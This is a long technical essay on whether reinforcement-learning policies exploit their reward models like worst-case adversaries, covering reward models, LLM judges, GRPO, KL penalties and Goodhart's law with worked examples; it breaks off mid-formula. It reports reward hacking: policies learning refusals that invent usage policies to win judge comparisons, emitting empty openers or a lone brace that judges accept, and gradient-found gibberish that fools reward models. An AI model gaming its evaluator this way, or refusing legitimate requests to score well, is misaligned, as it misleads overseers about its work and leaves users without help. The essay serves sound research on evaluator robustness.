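# Does a reinforcement-learning policy act as a worst-case adversary against its reward model?

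## Reward models, policy training and adversarial attacks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more useful or its reasoning more reliable. The model being trained is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to each prompt x. The base policy, π0, is the policy before reinforcement learning, and the evaluator is whatever scores the responses.

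Evaluators make mistakes, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well, even when the score is wrong. This resembles a problem in computer security, where an attacker looks for inputs that a system handles wrongly. Some researchers conclude that an evaluator used in training needs worst-case robustness, meaning that no input, however unlikely, causes a large error. Others reply that training is a far more limited search than an attack. The disagreement depends on details of how evaluators produce scores and how training uses them.

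### How evaluators score a response

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, in which the prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The annotator prefers another model's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that the position may have changed since the model's last update.

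A reward model is a neural network that condenses many such judgements, by humans or by other AI systems, into a numerical score r(x, y). It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. The standard way of fitting it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If y₁ is the response that the annotator chose and y₂ the one the annotator turned down, the model assumes that

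P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log P over the dataset. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal (P = 0.5) and 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher (P = 0.88). The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change the loss (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A reward of 7 therefore means little without the rewards of other responses to the same prompt for comparison.

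An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade responses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common setup for questions with known answers. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs YES or NO, which the training program converts into a reward of 1 or 0. When there is no reference answer, a judge can give a grade. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges grade responses from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge can also compare the policy's response with a second response, as *RRC* (2026) describes, and the reward is then the probability it assigns to the policy's response being better.

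For mathematics, a simpler alternative is a program that checks the final answer against a reference answer by fixed rules, but such programs often reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that model-based graders were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit once a policy trained against them.

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, whereas the evaluators above usually give one verdict on the whole. Its training data label each step as correct or incorrect. Developers have to combine the step scores into a single reward. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied two families of these models in *Reward Under Attack*. For Skywork's models, which estimate the chance of eventual success, they used the score of the last step. For Qwen's model, which looks for the first error,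 they used the lowest step score, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low reward.

### One step of policy training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each step begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy randomly samples a group of responses to each prompt, and the evaluator scores every response. For instance, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used 32 prompts with eight responses each, or 256 scored responses per step, for 300 steps.

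The algorithm next compares each response with the others in its group. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the formula for the advantage of response i:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/s,

where Rᵢ is its reward, μ the mean reward of the group and s the standard deviation. Suppose that a judge accepts one response out of eight. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the accepted response has an advantage of about +2.65 and each rejected one about −0.38. If the judge accepts six of the eight, an accepted response has an advantage of only +0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

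Finally the algorithm changes the policy's parameters, so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Leaving out some refinements, the direction of the change is the average over sampled responses of

A(y) · ∇ log π(y|x),

in which ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of response y. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one step. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The credit is coarse. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) emphasizes, every token in a response receives the same advantage. A solution with sound algebra and a boastful last line gets a single number for both.

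The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier. The algorithm differentiates the policy's log-probability, not the evaluator's score, so no gradient passes through the evaluator. A human marker who gave the same scores as a reward model would produce the same update. The update therefore contains no direct information about which change of wording would have raised a score. It depends on the responses the policy sampled and the scores they received, and a response the policy never samples contributes no reward. The evaluator normally stays frozen while the policy changes, and each new step samples from the changed policy.

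Many training runs add a charge for moving away from the base policy. The full objective is then to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π0).

E[r(x, y)] is the expected score, averaged over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy π samples. The symbol β stands for a non-negative number, set by the developers, that fixes the weight of the charge. KL(π‖π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the base policy. For a single prompt,

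KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)),

with the sum running over all possible responses, and the objective averages this over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the base policy rarely gives. A policy that always gives one response, to which the base policy assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. The KL penalty thus measures distance from the base policy and not quality, and how far it restrains a policy from using an evaluator's errors depends on where those errors lie. Some developers do without it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained with no KL penalty, and Liu, Yu and colleagues set β to zero by default because they did not find that the penalty improved results.

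Best-of-n sampling uses an evaluator without training the policy. A program draws n responses from a fixed policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used n = 500 to compare reward models for mathematics, and found that process reward models selected responses better than models trained only on outcome labels. Best-of-n is useful for studying evaluators because a single number, n, sets the amount of search. Raising n makes a good response more likely to turn up but, as Liu, Shi and Sun warn, also makes it easier to find a response that scores well by mistake.

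### Reward hacking

The proxy reward, r, is the score that the evaluator gives. The true reward, u(x, y), is the quality that its designers wanted it to measure. If both are on the same scale, then r = u + e, where e is the evaluator's error, and a policy can increase r through either term. Reward hacking means increasing r by exploiting the evaluator's errors, without the intended gain in u. The GRPO update cannot distinguish gains in u from gains in e because the algorithm receives only their sum, r.

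Liu, Yu and colleagues used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained policies against those judges. Some of the policies learned a stock answer that refuses the request, invents a usage policy that the request supposedly violates, and ends by calling the refusal appropriate. Both the smaller judges and gpt-oss-120b rewarded this answer. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a policy trained from the small model Llama-3.1-8B used such answers to win about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The true reward here is how well the response serves a user who asked for a story, and a refusal doesn't serve that user at all.

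### Adversarial examples and kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input constructed or selected because a model gets it wrong. The idea became prominent in image recognition, where changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice can alter the label a network assigns. Such small changes are harder to make in text, because an attacker has to replace one token with another, which may change the meaning.

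A reward model's scores are meaningful only in comparison, so a successful attack on one needs its own definition. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful when it produces two responses to a prompt and the reward model gives the higher score to the one with the lower true reward. Since nobody can observe true reward, they approximate it with human judges or a stronger model. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a reward model can misorder them by chance, so they added a stricter test in their simulated experiments. The adversarial response had to score above the reward model's average for ordinary responses, and its true reward had to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average true reward of ordinary responses.

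A deliberate attacker is a person or algorithm that searches for inputs of this kind, and attackers differ mainly in what they have access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the evaluator's parameters and can compute gradients of its score. The usual method for text is gradient-guided token search, which uses the gradient to identify token changes that would probably raise the score, favours those changes, and repeats the process many times. The resulting strings need not look like anything a person or a language model would write.

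In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the scores. Tiwari and colleagues classify reinforcement learning as a black-box attack because it needs only rewards from the evaluator. This classification describes the policy's access but doesn't specify what it searches for. Bukharin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they rewarded their adversarial policy for responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored low, which directs the search toward probable errors. Some of the responses it found had no punctuation and others had random text in the middle, yet leading reward models scored them highly. Ordinary policy training lacks this second term and rewards a high score regardless of how the policy gets it.

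People also attack evaluators by hand, based on some idea of how an evaluator might go wrong. For example, they can add to an answer an instruction to the evaluator or a confident claim that the answer is correct. A human attacker doesn't need gradients or many queries, and can use knowledge that can't be learned from scores.

### A grader that accepts an empty answer

In mathematics, some reward-model errors are indisputable. Zhao and colleagues were training a policy against an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, when the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was producing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently marked as correct. When they tested ten such contentless responses on other judges, including leading commercial models of the time, even a lone colon sometimes passed. Tiwari and colleagues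 saw a similar outcome with a different type of evaluator, Qwen's process reward model. Their policy collapsed into the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematical steps and therefore no incorrect ones. The policy's reward reached the maximum of 1.0, while its accuracy fell to zero.

How often a grader makes this mistake depends heavily on the grader and the string. Lyu and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, the share of cases in which a grader accepts a bad string as good, for 14 strings on 471 problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 3.2%. xVerify, a small specialized grader, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of them.

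Suppose a policy samples eight responses to a hard problem, of which seven are real attempts with wrong answers and the eighth is a lone "{". If the judge accepts the brace, that response gets the only reward in the group and an advantage of about +2.65. The update makes the brace more probable on that problem and perhaps on others, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. A person could have guessed that string, and a white-box search might have found it using the judge's gradients. In training, the policy can learn it only after sampling it by chance and having the judge accept it.

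## The claim that an optimizer is an adversary

The comparison between training and attack is older than today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) says that a machine-learning system has, "in some sense", an adversarial relationship with its reward function. The paper discusses agents that act in the world, such as a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and so closes its eyes. It argues that the agent may be powerful, while the reward function is static and cannot respond when the agent games it. One remedy it suggests is to make the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the robot rates highly but a human would rate low.

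Amodei and colleagues gave six sources of reward hacking and discussed adversarial examples under only one, the use of neural networks to judge abstract concepts. There they warned that a learned reward function might have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". They also noted that resistance to adversarial examples would address only a subset of the problem. The robot with its eyes closed falls outside that subset, because its designers rewarded the wrong thing and no neural network misread an input.

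*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) says that learned proxies have to withstand optimizers better, which it equates with becoming "more adversarially robust". An optimizer is anything that searches for high scores. If one neural network defines a utility function and another has the task of maximizing it, the second has an incentive to find and exploit any errors in the first. The paper's examples include students who take easier courses to raise their grade average, and a reinforcement-learning agent that scored highly in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. These examples show that optimizers find some of the errors in a proxy, but equating robustness to optimizers with worst-case robustness requires that they find the worst error. The paper also distinguishes attackers by their access and suggests that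 it may be practical to defend a system against an attacker with few queries, so even its own notion of adversarial robustness allows for limits on the search.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) set the goal of robustness to "powerful optimizers that aim to induce specific system responses", and dropped the usual assumption that an attacker can make only small changes to an input. They wrote that a model of human values that was fully robust in this sense "should be safe to optimize". They also gave a less demanding condition, which is to make gaming so difficult that the optimizer may have to pursue the objective correctly. An evaluator could meet this condition despite large errors, as long as exploiting them was harder than doing the task well.

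The most detailed statement comes from FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Its *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main system trained with the assistance of "helper" systems, such as reward models. It rates several training methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model gets "medium" for ability and "high" for incentive, while imitation of human demonstrations gets "medium" and "low". It describes an "inherently adversarial relationship" between the two systems because training optimizes the main system for the helper's output. However, it allows that the adversary might in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, and it involves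 no plan and no knowledge of how the helper works.

FAR AI's researchers did not find this reassuring, because many algorithms that produce adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool. A footnote acknowledges that these algorithms need gradients through the network, which policy training does not have. Their experiment with the board game Go is more relevant. They trained an adversarial policy against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, and it won 97% of its games after less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Beating KataGo by playing better Go would presumably have taken far more. The result suggests that a learning process can find an exploit quickly even when getting a high score without one is very hard, which is the counterpart of Hendrycks and Mazeika's condition.

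In the same essay, FAR AI's researchers would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if an attacker could always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. That is a lower bar than the essay's language about adversaries might suggest. Worst-case robustness, as defined above, rules out every large error, including those that nobody could find in practice and those that would do little harm.

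### The premises of the argument

Put together, these texts suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, whatever the source of the score.
2. Learned evaluators have inputs that they badly overrate.
3. The search that training carries out will reach those inputs.
4. Therefore an evaluator used in training must be robust in the worst case.

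The premise about high scores needs no experiment, because the update rule uses only the sum r = u + e. A KL penalty or a clipped update changes how far the policy moves, but it does not separate u from e.

There is strong evidence that evaluators badly overrate some inputs. FAR AI's researchers knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. More recently, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a policy to attack a reward model. A fixed random permutation turned the policy's output into gibberish before the reward model scored it. The mean score rose from −18.15 to +43.78, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged +17.48. By the end, every response in the evaluation outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, up from 1.125% before training. The attacker learned only from the scores, but the permutation meant that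 it started from gibberish, whereas an ordinary policy starts from fluent text.

The dispute is mainly over the premise about search, and depends largely on what "those inputs" means. The many known cases of reward hacking support the premise if the phrase means some of the inputs that the evaluator overrates, but the evidence is much weaker if it means the worst ones. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, 12 of the main runs ended in exploitation, and the loophole that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of them. They add that such a loophole can still take over later if the policy keeps sampling it, so the answer may depend on the length of the run. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) addresses the separate issue of speed. Its experiments measure how fast and how far GRPO exploits judges that accept some wrong answers from the first step of training.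 One hypothesis it tests is that the capability gap between the judge and the policy sets the pace.

The conclusion follows only on the stronger reading. If training reaches only some of an evaluator's errors, the evaluator has to be right only about the responses that training reaches, so worst-case robustness is sufficient but not necessary. The argument also assumes a fixed evaluator, but some critics reply that developers can retrain it as they find its errors. And it treats all large errors alike, although FAR AI's own definition of success depends on how much harm an error does.

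### Three meanings of "worst case"

People who disagree about the worst case often have different quantities in mind. For a single prompt x, with e = r − u as before, the largest error over all inputs is

e_all = max over y of e(x, y).

Worst-case robustness puts a limit on this number. It depends on the evaluator alone and would be the same for any policy.

Now suppose that the policy may move only a certain distance from the base policy. The largest average error that any such policy could have is

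e_δ = max over π with KL(π‖π0) ≤ δ of Σ π(y|x) · e(x, y),

where δ is the allowed KL divergence. This is also a worst case, because it assumes that somebody picks the most damaging policy within the limit. It depends on the base policy as well as the evaluator, since a policy has to use up more of its KL allowance to give weight to responses that the base policy hardly ever produces.

Finally, if π_T is the policy at the end of training, its average error is

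e_train = Σ π_T(y|x) · e(x, y).

Users of the trained model encounter this error. If π_T is within distance δ of the base policy, then e_train ≤ e_δ ≤ e_all. A made-up example with four possible responses to a mathematics problem shows how large the gaps can be.

| Response | Base probability | True reward u | Proxy reward r | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
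| Plain wrong solution | 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong solution with a confident claim to be correct | 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Gibberish string | 0.000001 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The largest error, e_all, is 20, and it belongs to the gibberish. By the worst-case standard this evaluator is terrible.

To find e_train, suppose that training exactly maximizes the KL-penalized objective with a penalty weight β of 2. The optimal policy's probabilities are then the base probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. This policy gives the correct solution 73.5% of the time, each kind of wrong solution about 13% of the time, and the gibberish 0.15% of the time. Its average error is 0.57, compared with 0.40 for the base policy, and its average true reward is 6.4, twice the base policy's 3.2.

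The trained policy has a KL divergence of 0.79 from the base policy. Among all policies within that distance, the one with the largest average error gives the confident wrong solution 48% of the time and the gibberish 3% of the time, which makes e_δ about 2.57. The three quantities are therefore 20, 2.57 and 0.57. The policy with the largest average error has an average proxy reward of only 5.2, against 7.0 for the trained policy, so training that maximized the proxy reward would not produce it.

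A modest change to the example, lowering β from 2 to 1, makes it favour the claim that an optimizer is an adversary. The exact optimum now produces the gibberish 43% of the time. The average error, e_train, rises to 8.8, which is much closer to the worst case, and true reward falls back to 4.3.

But a real training run might not find that optimum. Lyu and colleagues' runs drew 76,800 responses each. If the probability of the gibberish stayed at one in a million, such a run would have about a 7% chance of sampling it at least once. If it never came up and training otherwise reached the optimum for β = 1, the policy would give the correct solution 93% of the time, with an average error of 0.25 and a true reward of 7.6. So with the same evaluator and objective, e_train is 8.8 or 0.25 depending on whether the run samples that one string.

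### How a policy's search differs from an attacker's

An attacker and a policy differ most in their objective. A deliberate attacker looks for a high score together with low quality, since a good response with a high score is no use as an attack. Policy training selects for the score alone, and it can gain score by improving the response. How the gain divides between the two can be worked out exactly for the kind of optimal policy used in the example. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimization. As λ increases,

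rate of change of E[u] = Var(u) + Cov(u, e),

rate of change of E[e] = Var(e) + Cov(u, e).

Var is the variance of a quantity among the responses the policy currently gives, and Cov(u, e) is the covariance, which is negative when worse responses tend to have larger errors. True reward rises quickly when the policy's responses vary a lot in quality, and error rises quickly when they vary a lot in how much the evaluator overrates them.

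For the four responses above, the initial variances are 5.76 for true reward and 1.44 for error, and the covariance is −0.48. True reward therefore initially rises at a rate of 5.28 and error at 0.96, so about 85% of the initial gain in score comes from true reward. The gibberish has an enormous error but adds only 0.0004 to the variance of the error, because the base policy almost never produces it. An attacker who selected for error instead of score would lower true reward from the start, at a rate of 0.48.

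This makes precise the idea that a policy improves honestly where that is easier, and shows when the idea fails. The variances change during training. Once the policy solves most problems correctly, its responses differ little in quality, and the reward model's errors account for more of the remaining differences in score. Problems far beyond the policy's ability have the same effect from the start, because all its honest attempts get roughly the same low reward.

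A policy also has less access than a worst-case adversary, because its training has the evaluator's scores but not its gradients. FAR AI's researchers call this access "grey box", and keep "black box" for an adversary that knows only in general terms how the evaluation might work. They point out that human researchers have carried out many successful attacks with only this general knowledge. A language model may have picked up similar knowledge from its training text, including what graders tend to like. If so, the base policy already produces some exploits with appreciable probability, and the lack of gradients offers little protection against them.

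*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised an early objection to the attack analogy: an agent, unlike a maker of adversarial examples, is not necessarily free to synthesize any input. It has to bring about misleading observations through its actions in an environment. A robot, for example, cannot put arbitrary pixels in front of its own camera. This constraint is largely absent for language models, because the response goes straight to the evaluator and the policy can in principle write any string. The policy may still never write a particular misleading string, however, if the probability of producing it is too low.

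*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such limits matter in theory. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can have this relationship only if one of them is constant, meaning that it does not distinguish between policies. Any useful but imperfect proxy is therefore hackable somewhere in that set. For any finite set of policies, by contrast, there is at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions. The theorem about all policies establishes that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but not that training would make that change, so it supports the premise about overrated inputs more than the premise about search.

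An attacker can use all its computation on a single prompt and needs only one success, whereas a training run spreads its samples over many prompts, so an exploit that works on only one problem will rarely come up again. But if an exploit works on many problems, each reward from the evaluator makes it more probable, and later steps sample it more often and reinforce it further. The 76,800 samples in Lyu and colleagues' runs were therefore not independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a single exploit found early in a run can change what the policy tries for the rest of it.

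Training looks worse than an attack because it does not stop at the first failure. By Bukharin and colleagues' definition, an attacker needs only one misordered pair of responses, but training continues until developers end it. Amodei and colleagues observed that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". An adversarial example is one failure on one input, whereas a policy that finds an exploit in training may come to use it routinely.

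### Which kind of Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds, only one of which involves an adversary. If policy training falls under one of the other three, an evaluator may need different protection from what a security engineer would build.

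In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Suppose that true reward and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The expected true reward of a response with score r is then

E[u] + (r − E[r]) · Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(e)).

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better response. If this were the only kind of error, more training would never do harm.

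Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it did. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true reward, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and then optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it fitted the curve

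gold score = d(a − b·d),

in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. Gao and colleagues linked the regressional kind to a, and attributed the decline, which b controls, mostly to the extremal kind.

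Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the proxy may be too simple a model of the relationship, which shows only outside the range of the original observations, or the relationship itself may change at some point. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy trained against it will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. The empty answers that Zhao and colleagues' judge graded wrongly are another example, because a grader meant for attempted solutions had to grade responses that attempted nothing. To protect against such errors, the evaluator has to be accurate on the unusual responses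 that training produces. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b shrank smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, without any defence against deliberate attack.

Rare but very large errors are especially dangerous here. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. The gibberish in the four-response example forms such a tail, with a probability of one in a million and an error of 20.

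The causal kind arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. A policy that learns to state confidently that its answer is correct likewise raises its score without changing the solution. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments, so we cannot tell from their curves how much each contributed.

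Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The standard illustration, which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, is the story that the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people who understood the bounty bred new cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from what they call a non-causal cobra effect, in which the person in charge uses an incentive to align an agent with the metric, and the agent's selection pressure then produces regressional or extremal errors. Policy training fits the non-causal case closely. The developers supply the incentive and the update applies the pressure, and the policy needs neither a prior goal nor any understanding of the evaluator.

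So "adversarial" can describe the incentive accurately but mislead readers about the mechanism. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the four-way scheme, also objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal categories are defined in terms of statistics. The objection about definitions was later partly withdrawn. The distinction still matters for evaluators, because a statistical failure depends on how often the policy produces certain responses, while an agent that understood the evaluator could aim at a weakness it had never sampled.

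Training may produce a different kind of Goodhart failure as optimization gets stronger. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggested that the kinds tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial. They argued that a search over a sufficiently rich space is bound to include some candidates that implement adversarial strategies. Gao and colleagues saw no sign of the adversarial stage. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy to almost the same extent, though one might have expected the larger policy to exploit it more. They compared only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 family, and judged these models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. They warned that the regular curves they had measured might break down if later models could do so.

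## How a KL penalty limits the errors a policy can use

In the four-response example, lowering the penalty weight β from 2 to 1 raised the optimal policy's use of the gibberish string from 0.15% to 43%. The formula for the optimal penalized policy explains this jump and also gives the KL divergence required for a policy to use any given error.

### The optimal penalized policy

For a single prompt, and leaving x out of the notation, training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

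Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π0).

Define a second policy by

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) turns the objective into

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of π0. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound on the damage from a faulty reward, and the bound holds for any training method that ends in such a tilt.

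Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π0(y₁)/π0(y₂))·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If a flawed string has base probability q and scores Δ points more than the policy's other responses, its odds against them are about q·exp(Δ/β), which reaches 1 when Δ = β·log(1/q). Here log(1/q) measures the string's improbability in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. An error is therefore worth using heavily only if its extra reward exceeds β times its improbability under the base policy.

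The gibberish string has a base probability of one in a million, a surprisal of 13.8 nats, so it needs a lead of 13.8β points over the other responses to reach even odds against all of them combined. At β = 2 it needed 27.6 points and had about 14.6. At β = 1 it needed 13.8 and had about 13.5, almost enough. The lead is measured from an average of the other responses' scores, calculated by averaging exp(r/β) and converting the result back into points, which gives high scores more weight. The string's probability rises abruptly as β falls because every additional β points of reward multiply its odds by 2.7.

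The same rule determines which exploits a given penalty weight can prevent. The table is for an exploit that gains one point, as when a judge gives 1 for an accepted answer and all the policy's attempts without the exploit get 0.

| Penalty weight β | Improbability that one point outweighs | Base probability of such a string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.04 | 25 nats | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 100 nats | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
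| 0.001 | 1,000 nats | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

It also follows that two responses with the same score keep the same odds relative to each other as under the base policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this to graders that only accept or reject. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the share of them that are wrong is the same as under the base policy for any value of β. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time and outputs a lone brace, which the judge accepts, 0.01% of the time. About 1% of the rewarded responses are then braces under both the base policy and the optimal one. On a much harder problem, which the base policy solves once in ten million attempts, nearly all the rewarded responses are braces. No penalty weight can make the solution likely while keeping the brace unlikely, because the solution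 is less probable under the base policy, with a negative log-probability of 16 nats against 9 for the brace.

Real training does not reach this optimum exactly. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a model tiny enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer, and a grader that accepted certain wrong answers. When the grader accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 made that answer less likely because all the problems shared parameters. The share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 pulled the policy back to the base policy's mix of right and wrong answers, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, GRPO without a penalty raised the wrong share by 66 percentage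 points. In that case, staying close to the base policy's mix would help.

### The price of a rare string

A policy doesn't have to use an exploit on every prompt. Suppose it behaves like the base policy except that, a fraction α of the time, it outputs one fixed string with base probability q. If α is much larger than q, its divergence from the base policy is

KL ≈ α·log(α/q) + (1 − α)·log(1 − α).

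For small α the second term is about −α, which is minor, so the cost is roughly α·log(α/q).

If a string has q = 10⁻¹² and the policy uses it 1% of the time, the leading term is 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻¹²) = 0.01 × 23.0 = 0.23 nats, and the total is about 0.22. The trained policy in the four-response example moved much further, 0.79 nats, mostly by solving more problems. With β = 0.1, the added reward offsets the penalty if the string scores 2.2 points above the average response.

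The second case comes from an actual attack. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran a gradient-guided token search against Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best string they found had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1339.70 under the chat model Llama 2 7B, which means a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². If it filled the 133 tokens that the search allowed, each token had on average a chance of about 1 in 24,000. Using the string 1% of the time costs

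0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats,

about 60 times the price of the string in the first case. The paper's printed formula has a minus sign in front of 1339.70. That would make the divergence −13.44, which is impossible, but the paper's stated result of 13.35 is correct.

Kwa and colleagues give the string's gain in reward as only 0.0257, which is 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329). Their printed expression subtracts 0.3329 instead, which would give 0.0190. The stated gain is right if the base policy's average reward was −0.3329. In that case, the gain exceeds the KL penalty only if β is below 0.0257/13.35, or about 0.0019. If the average was +0.3329, the limit is about 0.0014.

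Even this overstates how likely the policy is to use the attack string, because it compares the string with an unimproved base policy. A policy that keeps only the highest-scoring fraction f of the base policy's responses has a divergence of log(1/f). With a divergence of 13.35 nats, it could give only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of those responses. Kwa and colleagues point out that this kind of selection gains far more reward than the attack string does.

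A KL penalty thus protects well against the strings that gradient attacks produce, at least when their reward is as modest as this one's, but poorly against anything a language model might plausibly write. The base policy in the four-response example confidently claimed to be correct 10% of the time, so the negative log-probability of that claim is only 2.3 nats.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

So far the extra reward Δ has been a fixed number. Kwa and colleagues asked what happens when some responses, however rare, have rewards without limit. The answer depends on how fast the probability of a high reward falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

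exp(a·t)·P(r > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

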